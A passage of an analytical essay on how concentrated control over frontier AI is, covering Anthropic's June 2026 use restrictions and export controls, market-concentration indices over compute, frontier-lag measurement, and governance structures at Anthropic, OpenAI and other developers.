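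This episode supports the commenter's main point. Anthropic could change what customers were able to do with a model while still giving them access to it. Contracts didn't protect the users it was targeting, because the terms favored Anthropic.

Dependence on customers gave somewhat better protection, though not to the people the policy affected. Anthropic could have lost the affected 0.03% of requests without much effect on its revenue, unless the organisations that sent them took the rest of their business elsewhere too. According to The Decoder, its annualised revenue had just grown fivefold in five months, to nearly $50 billion. Amazon likewise needs customers but can do without almost any particular one. A developer's need for revenue therefore protects common uses of AI, such as writing and programming, much better than it protects attempts to build a rival model, even though those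 attempts largely determine how many developers there will be at the frontier.

Large customers may have more influence. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 because Anthropic stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. By November, eligible customers could use the newer Fable 5.2 without this storage, although nobody has shown that Microsoft's objection was the reason. The design company Figma, by contrast, could only withdraw from its partnership with Anthropic. It had agreed to be a partner for the launch of Anthropic's design tool, but shortly before the launch Anthropic expanded the tool to compete directly with Figma's products.

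People who thought the secrecy was wrong still disagreed about the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help anyone else develop frontier models, even if some of those reasons were commercial. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. Both could be right. Companies are normally free to refuse to help their competitors, but a refusal does more harm when there are few alternatives. In June 2026, a researcher whom Anthropic turned away could still try OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model.

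A government can also overrule the developer. The US government did this to Anthropic within four days of the release, a period in which Anthropic had also tried to overrule some of its users. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from both models. Anthropic, which had no reliable way to tell who was a foreigner, disabled the models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

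By November Anthropic had built the restriction on AI research into the model itself. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in skills such as improving the design of language models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Fable 5.2 through their clouds, but none of them can switch on a skill the model never acquired. Having more providers would protect users if one cut them off, but not if the developer made the model worse. Anthropic's own staff would face the same limit when using this model, although the company could train another model without the limit.

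### Concentration between projects and within them

Barnett's dimensions mostly treat a company as a single actor, while Davidson and colleagues separate concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. They expect fewer projects at the frontier because training costs are rising, because the first project to automate its research might leave the others behind, and because a government might merge several projects into one. They also list reasons to expect more projects, including cheaper ways of catching up and the theft of model weights, but find these reasons weaker.

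Concentration within a project means that a few members have AI capabilities that their colleagues lack. In 2025, many employees of AI companies could use models with few safeguards some months before the public got restricted versions. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to limit their staff's access as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could still demand full access by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security. Companies give researchers access now because they need it to do their jobs, so if AI did those jobs, only the leaders might keep their access.

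The number of projects and the number of people with power inside each can therefore move in opposite directions. If the number of leading companies rose from three to six, but each replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive, six people could do what had previously required the cooperation of thousands. Control would still look less concentrated if measured by the number of companies.

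Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that AI could let leaders stop depending on their inner circles as well as their workforces. A head of state might no longer need generals and senior officials, and a company's leader might no longer need the board and senior executives. We therefore have to count the people a decision really depends on, whether or not they have a vote.

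### Deciding groups and blocking groups

The deciding group is the smallest set of people whose agreement is enough to make a given decision about frontier AI, and the blocking group is the smallest set who can stop it.

If a committee of *n* people needs *q* votes to release a model, the deciding group has *q* members. The blocking group has *n* − *q* + 1, because if that many people refuse, only *q* − 1 votes remain. In a committee of seven that decides by simple majority, both groups have four members. If release requires five votes, three people can stop it. If it requires all seven, any one member can. Requiring more votes so that a few people can't release a model alone therefore makes it easier for a few people to block a release.

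The deciding group can include people who have no vote. If four members vote to train a model but the only engineers who can do it refuse, the model doesn't get trained, so the deciding group has to include some engineers. If the committee replaces the engineers with AI, the deciding group shrinks even though the voting rules stay the same. People who can only complain or persuade belong to neither group. The researchers who objected to Anthropic's policy in June got much of what they wanted, but Anthropic could have ignored them.

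With rival projects, the count depends on whether one project is enough to bring about a result or all of them must take part. Suppose there are three companies, each with a chief executive who can decide alone. Any one of them can start a dangerous training run, but preventing one requires all three to hold back, and a pause in training requires all three to agree. Adding a fourth company makes dangerous training harder to prevent and a pause harder to agree on, but doesn't make it harder for one reckless person to go ahead.

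The groups also differ from decision to decision:

- **Training** a frontier model takes chips, electricity and money as well as a developer's consent. A supplier can block it if the developer has nowhere else to go.
- **Releasing** a model takes only one developer. If the developer publishes the weights, opponents have to stop it beforehand.
- **Withholding** one model is up to its developer. Keeping a capability from the public requires every developer that has it to withhold it.
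- **Altering** a model with private weights is also up to its developer, as Anthropic's customers found. If the weights are public, anyone can alter their own copy but nobody can alter all the copies.
- **Shutting down** a model with private weights takes its developer, or a government that can give the developer orders. To shut down an open-weight model, everyone with a copy would have to delete it.

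All these counts depend on people knowing what is going on. Secrecy can prevent people from using a power to block that they formally have. A customer who doesn't realise that a company is giving bad answers on purpose can't leave in protest. If Anthropic had left its policy out of the system card, the outcry would have come much later, if at all.

### Four arrangements compared

The table shows the size of the deciding group, followed by the size of the blocking group, for four simplified arrangements. In all four, one person runs each project, the projects are equally capable, and no outside authority can interfere. Fifty stands for "many".

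| Arrangement | Someone trains a stronger model | Nobody outside gets the best models | Users lose a model they already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Three rival companies | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One company with a billion users | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fifty open-weight developers | 1, 50 | 50, 1 | everyone with a copy, 1 |

A single state project is concentrated in development and provision, and also in direction if officials decide what the AI does. The law could make control less concentrated by requiring its director, a legislative committee and a court to all consent before the project releases a model. No one person could then decide on a release, whereas the head of a private company might be able to. But Davidson and colleagues warn that with only one project, there might be no outsiders with enough expertise to check its models for secret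 loyalties. The government and army would also depend on a single supplier. Both conditions would make formal checks harder to enforce, which is a serious problem for plans to merge Western AI development into one project, such as those that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines.

Three rival companies are a mixed case. Development is clearly concentrated, but no company can deny the public access by itself, and unhappy customers can switch. The main danger is that one company can impose a risk on everyone. The table probably makes the companies look more independent than they would be. If one official could halt all three, the blocking group for training would fall from three people to one. This case also assumes that the companies stay roughly level. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce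 three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A company with a four-month lead might then have hardly any rivals.

The company with a billion users should count as concentrated control, though it may seem odd that it has the same numbers as the state project. Its users couldn't train the next model, prevent changes to the current one or keep it running. They could threaten to leave, but there would be no comparable company to go to. Barnett would say that direction is dispersed here, and in ordinary circumstances he would be right, because people would use the AI for many different purposes, while a state project might allow only a few. This variety offers some protection against a world in which all AI systems do the same thing, but very little against a chief executive who wants to turn the systems against their users.

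Of the four cases, control is least concentrated with fifty open-weight developers. None of them could withdraw a model that people had downloaded, or secretly make its answers worse. But there may be nobody who can stop a dangerous use. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects small, decentralised models to become easier to modify and to train without detection, which would undermine rules based on the assumption that powerful AI needs enormous compute.

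Even this arrangement could be more concentrated than it appears. If most of the fifty only adapt weights from one or two large companies, those companies decide whether there will be a better model to adapt next year. If open-weight models trail the frontier, a few developers with private weights still control the most capable systems. Users also need chips to run the models they download, and the owners of the big data centers could refuse to run a model even if anyone is free to copy it. Stead and Hobbs treat unequal access to hardware as a separate route to concentrated power.

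## Measuring concentration across companies and countries

The sizes of the deciding and blocking groups don't show whether one developer is much stronger than another. For example, counting six companies overstates the competition if one of them has 90% of the chips. Competition authorities have measured such differences in other industries for decades, and their methods work fairly well for AI if one is careful about what to count. But shares of chips or sales don't measure how good a developer's models are, so we also need to know how far behind the weaker developers are.

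### From shares to an index

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few companies. In a market of five companies with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the largest three have 75%. They would also have 75% if one company had 73% and twenty-seven others had 1% each, although that market is far more concentrated.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index avoids this problem. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. The five developers give 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, while the market with one giant gives 5,356. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

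Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of developers, which is how many equal-sized developers would produce the same index. For the five developers this is 10,000 / 2,250, or about 4.4. If the top two merged, the new company would have a 55% share and the index would rise to 3,025 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 3,750, equivalent to about 2.7 effective developers. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, in this case 2 × 30 × 25 = 1,500.

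The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, in the current US merger guidelines, treats a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. A merger of the top two companies would far exceed all of these thresholds. Even a merger of the smallest two would be presumed illegal, since it would raise the index by 300, to 2,550. The companies could still try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

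These thresholds are conventions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2010 guidelines used 2,500 and 200, and the authorities lowered both figures in 2023. The five developers' market would have been below the old 2,500 threshold before any merger. The guidelines also apply only to mergers, so they would not cover a company that reached 55% by building better models. And they exist to protect competition, but a market could be competitive enough to keep prices down and still leave one company with a dangerous amount of power.

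### Compute by developer and by owner

The imaginary market is close to the real one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If these five were the whole market, their shares would be about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. The index would be about 2,220, which corresponds to 4.5 effective developers.

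The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which might have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. With 2.5 million, it would have been well above OpenAI's central estimate, but the index would have risen only to about 2,450. We can therefore be fairly confident about how concentrated the group was, even though we can't be sure which company led.

The choice of market matters much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 and that these five developers used less than half of them. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. The five developers' shares of all that compute would contribute only about 330 points to the index. If every other user were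 small, the market would have about 30 effective users of compute.

The higher index is better for judging who can train a frontier model now, because most of those other users aren't trying to. But the remaining compute still matters, since a newcomer might be able to rent it, and there may be less of it in future. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Even if they divided that 80% equally, the index would be at least 3,200. The trend is too short to make this a forecast, but the example is a good reason not to rely on spare capacity.

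OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Google's share adds 625 points to the index, and the other four companies add at least 529, the total if their shares were equal. The index for ownership is therefore at least about 1,150, equivalent to at most 8.7 effective owners. Google and Meta are the only companies among both the five biggest owners and the five developers.

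### Countries and chip makers

Control is much more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Those two shares alone give an index of 5,284, so there are fewer than two effective countries. All five developers in the compute estimates are American, and they would count as one developer if the US government could give orders to all of them, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

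| What the shares measure | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five frontier developers, as shares of their total | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
| The same compute, as shares of the world total | at least 330 | at most 30 |
| Ownership of the world's compute | at least 1,150 | at most 8.7 |
| Compute by country | at least 5,280 | at most 1.9 |
| The five frontier developers, by home country | 10,000 | 1 |

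China's share is hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute, about half the share in the customs estimate. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference, since the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that this estimate excludes compute in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

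China can't easily make up the difference itself. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. Huawei's share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

Google is a more serious alternative to Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice the previous quarter's total and more than OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025. Google's chips give AI developers a real choice of chip designer, but do much less to reduce their dependence on TSMC for manufacturing. Chip purchases are concentrated too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data-center revenue.

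### Which models people use

Model use is harder to measure than chips, and the result depends on the unit. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so one way to measure use is to count the tokens each model processes. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* reports that Chinese open-weight models went from a negligible share to a majority of tokens in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

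Both figures could be right, because open-weight models are cheap and a company that runs one on its own servers may pay the developer nothing. OpenRouter's customers are also probably not typical, since people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't appear in its data. A high share of tokens on OpenRouter is good evidence that some programmers readily switch models, but poor evidence about the whole market.

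Nobody has good figures for how much people use downloaded models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company that generates a billion tokens with a downloaded model on its own server is much less dependent on the developer than one that gets a billion tokens from a model Anthropic can change overnight, because the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copy.

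### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure the frontier lag by finding a past frontier model that was about as good as the follower's best model today and counting the months since its release. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index for its estimate for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which no frontier model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its October 2025 study. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the old frontier model would raise the lag to six months, so the estimate depends on how one treats statistical uncertainty. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

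The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some weren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on them.

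Outsiders have found much the same pattern, which matters because a US agency might be biased towards finding that a Chinese model is behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The longer lags are probably more accurate, because a developer can tune a model for a public benchmark without making it better at anything else.

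The lag seems to be shorter in hacking. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, but similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the same model was 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by 6 to 7 months. The institutes used different tests, so these figures don't reliably show a trend.

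Rankings change even faster. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, but Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if chip-rental rules and American companies' defences against distillation slow their development.

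Open-weight models and Chinese models only partly overlap, and their lags have different implications for concentration. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its strongest Qwen models private, while OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of their smaller models. A Chinese company that catches up adds another powerful developer, but it makes users less dependent on developers only if it publishes its models' weights.

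### Percentages and months can both mislead

Some analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's model had scored 83.4. But on Artificial Analysis's index in November, the best Chinese model scored 28% lower than Claude Fable 5.2, with 47 against 65, according to Tom's Hardware. The two comparisons use different models and dates, but the larger problem is that the percentage depends on how hard the test is. If a test contains many questions that every good model can answer, their scores will be nearly the same.

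CAISI avoids some of this by estimating a model's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale. The chance of success depends on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts the results to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On one mathematics test, which was too easy to separate them, they scored 97% and 100%. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 78%.

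A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but it is misleading when progress speeds up. If the leading developer's models improve by one point a month, a developer 12 months behind is 12 points behind. If the leader's pace doubles to two points a month, a developer six months behind is also 12 points behind. The halved lag would look like rapid catching up, but the gap in capability would be the same. This matters now because METR thinks the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

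The lag is even less informative just after a speed-up. Suppose that the leader and a follower both improve by one point a month and the follower is six months behind. The leader then doubles its pace, but the follower doesn't:

| Months since the speed-up | Gap in points | Lag in months | Months to catch up if the leader stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 9 | 18 |

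For the first six months the lag doesn't change, because the follower is still matching models the leader built before the speed-up. Meanwhile the gap in capability doubles. Someone who looked only at the lag would see no sign that control was becoming more concentrated until six months after the change began.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores to calculate that, in June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, still well below the new Claude Fable 5's 60.

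The best measure depends on the purpose. Hospitals need the lag in months if they want to know how long they have to fix their software before criminals can download a new hacking capability. The gap in capability is a better measure of how much more one company could do than everyone else. A government considering a pause needs to know how long rivals would take to reach the leader's current level, which is given in the last column of the table.

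Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. More precise measurement wouldn't settle the question, because the answer also depends on how much risk people will accept. But it would at least stop them from assuming that a six-month lag allows exactly a six-month pause. A slower rival might need a year to catch up, or much less time if it stole the weights.

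### Models that outsiders can't test

All these lags are between models that outsiders can test. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't check how much more powerful the unreleased models are. Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may understate the true lag, because leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

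If the best public model is four months ahead of the best open-weight model, and its developer will release a finished successor in three months, the developer's real lead is closer to seven months. Followers may have unreleased models too, which would reduce that lead. But a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its head start on that model, while a company that keeps the weights private can use the model internally for as long as it likes.

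CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of how much a restricted model can affect a comparison. On a benchmark that asks models to turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The best generally available model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations, scored 57%. Including the restricted model nearly doubles the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top scorer. On a set of hacking puzzles, though, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview.

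Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Axios. If the companies did this, the measured lag between open-weight and frontier models would probably shrink, because open-weight developers would be catching up with public models that had stopped improving. Meanwhile, the companies would continue to improve their internal models, so control over AI would become more concentrated while the usual charts showed it becoming less so.

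### Counting the same control twice

Most other errors come from treating things as independent when they aren't. If fifty equally popular AI apps all send their users' requests to the same private model, counting apps gives an index of 200 and fifty effective competitors, but counting models gives an index of 10,000 and only one. The apps may compete on price and design, but the model's developer could degrade all of them at once.

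Cloud companies cause a similar problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' models on their own servers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this compute belongs to the developer or the cloud company. Counting it as OpenAI's would have increased OpenAI's total by around 25% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It makes sense to assign the compute to the developer when studying who can change a model, and to the cloud company when studying who can cut off access. Assigning it to both would count the same chips twice.

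Rivals also supply each other. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If we move those chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and leave the other December 2025 figures alone, the index rises only from about 2,220 to 2,360. But Anthropic would then rent a fifth of its compute from SpaceX, and the index doesn't measure that dependence because it is calculated only from the sizes of the companies' shares.

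Investments are harder still to count. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic. If Google's stake gave it full control, combining Google's and Anthropic's shares of compute would add 2 × 26 × 19, or about 1,000 points, to the index and reduce the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1. That is an upper limit on how much the stake increases concentration, because an investor without enough votes can't give a company orders. But the investor still benefits when its rival does well, so the true effective number is probably between 3.1 and 4.5.

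Distillation creates a dependence that ownership records don't show. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI relies on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese developers deny this. If the committee is right, these developers are less independent than their scores suggest. They could still run and alter their existing models, whatever American companies did. But if they could no longer learn from American models, their next ones might come much more slowly, and they would then fall further behind even if nobody at the frontier sped up.

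## Finding who decides inside companies and governments

A few people inside each company make its decisions, and they need the cooperation of employees, investors, suppliers and officials who might refuse. An index of market shares leaves this out because it treats each company as a single actor. Before we can say how many people would have to agree to something dangerous, we have to identify both those who decide and those who could refuse.

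### Tracing a decision

The easiest way to find who decides is to pick one decision, such as whether Anthropic releases a new model, and start with the people who would carry it out, in this case the engineers who would put the model on servers. We then ask who gives them orders, who can dismiss that person, and who chooses the people with the power to dismiss, until we reach someone nobody can remove. Next we look for outsiders who could stop the release, such as a cloud company that supplies the chips or an official with emergency powers. The deciding and blocking groups for the release both come from this list of people.

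*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a chain of control over Claude. Shareholders and a trust choose Anthropic's directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train, price and moderate Claude. People near the top have a lot of power in a crisis but rarely make ordinary decisions. Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so it would be a mistake to blame them for a particular restriction on Claude. They could only replace directors who tolerated it.

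The most useful decision to trace is whether to dismiss the chief executive, because anyone who can credibly threaten dismissal has some influence over everything the chief executive does.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The most detailed recent record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before its planned initial public offering. Two special shares carry most of the power but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Members of the public therefore could not outvote that company on these matters, however many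 shares they bought. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold non-voting shares.

Anthropic's founders have votes far out of proportion to their stake. They own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts another block of 847 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders must own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

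Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, so four of them can decide a general shareholder matter. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same way as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if the number of founders stays below three for 90 days. If three remained, two would be a majority, so the deciding group could shrink from four people to two without anyone changing the rules.

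The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace directors who refused. A vacancy on the board could matter here, because the filing gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, which means a majority of the seats and not necessarily of the people at a meeting. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats in early October, of which the trust elected four, but one of those four was empty. The trust's three directors could tie with the other three but not outvote them, and the chief executive breaks ties. It would be strange if he could break a tie in a vote on his own job, and the trustees could avoid the question by filling the seat.

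Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the filing, that the founders may also be able to overrule the trust if they have the employees on their side. Employees would get votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this. Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the Federal Reserve, and one does physics research at Harvard. They may be excellent judges of a chief executive's honesty, but they would probably need help from Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge whether a model is safe.

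Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives directors a legal defence if they sacrifice profit for safety, but the public has little power to make them do so because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty.

### How the other developers compare

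Unequal voting rights are common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed in its annual report for 2024 that its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of the votes. Neither had a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide the outcome if the two disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic, which has seven founders, with SpaceX, whose recent IPO concentrated power in Elon Musk.

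A foundation, rather than its founders, controls OpenAI. Under the structure OpenAI published in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but only the Foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors. The two boards had almost the same members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the power to replace the company's directors lay largely with those directors themselves.

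| Company | Who has most shareholder votes | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (after the planned IPO) | Seven founders, with 50.1% | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders normally choose the rest | The board |
| OpenAI (October 2025) | No single holder | The Foundation's board | The company's board |
| Alphabet (end of 2024) | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board |
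| Meta (2025) | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg is chief executive and can replace it |
| SpaceX (2026) | Musk | Musk | The board, but Musk is chief executive and can replace it |

Control is most concentrated at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive chooses the board that is supposed to supervise him. Other shareholders can complain, but they can't force a change. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist shareholders on child safety for years, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect, because Dario Amodei would need the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote and still couldn't choose most of the directors. But the founders are close colleagues, two of them are siblings, and the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI. If they nearly always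 agree, requiring four votes gives outsiders very little protection.

### OpenAI's board and staff in 2023

Few boards have had as much formal power over a chief executive as OpenAI's had in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors had no duty to make money for investors, and shareholders couldn't vote them out. In November, four of the six directors, the minimum needed, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them.

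Altman was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, from venture capitalists, and from staff who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, signed the letter too. Two of the others resigned from the board. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal.

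The four directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because a new chief executive would have needed staff to run the company. The staff had no vote but were still part of the blocking group. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could give them salaries and chips the next day. Formal powers can still matter. The directors gave the staff little explanation, and a board that had better evidence, or had explained itself, might have kept enough of them to run the company without Altman.

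When worried customers and investors asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it couldn't. Anthropic's biggest commercial partners now have fewer formal rights than ordinary shareholders, but they supply its computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity. A company with such bills can't easily ignore its suppliers or a mass resignation. If Mowshowitz is right about the employees' votes, the founders and staff could defeat Anthropic's trustees without threatening to quit.

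### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Employees have much less power when only a few object. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

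The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and the rule may be too strict to let an evaluator learn what it needs to know. To judge the case, we would need to see the policy, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by people who weren't working on safety. Either way, OpenAI didn't need any outsider's consent to remove three people who were in a position to warn outsiders. Even if the company was right about the policy, other employees now have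 a reason to hesitate before talking to an evaluator.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

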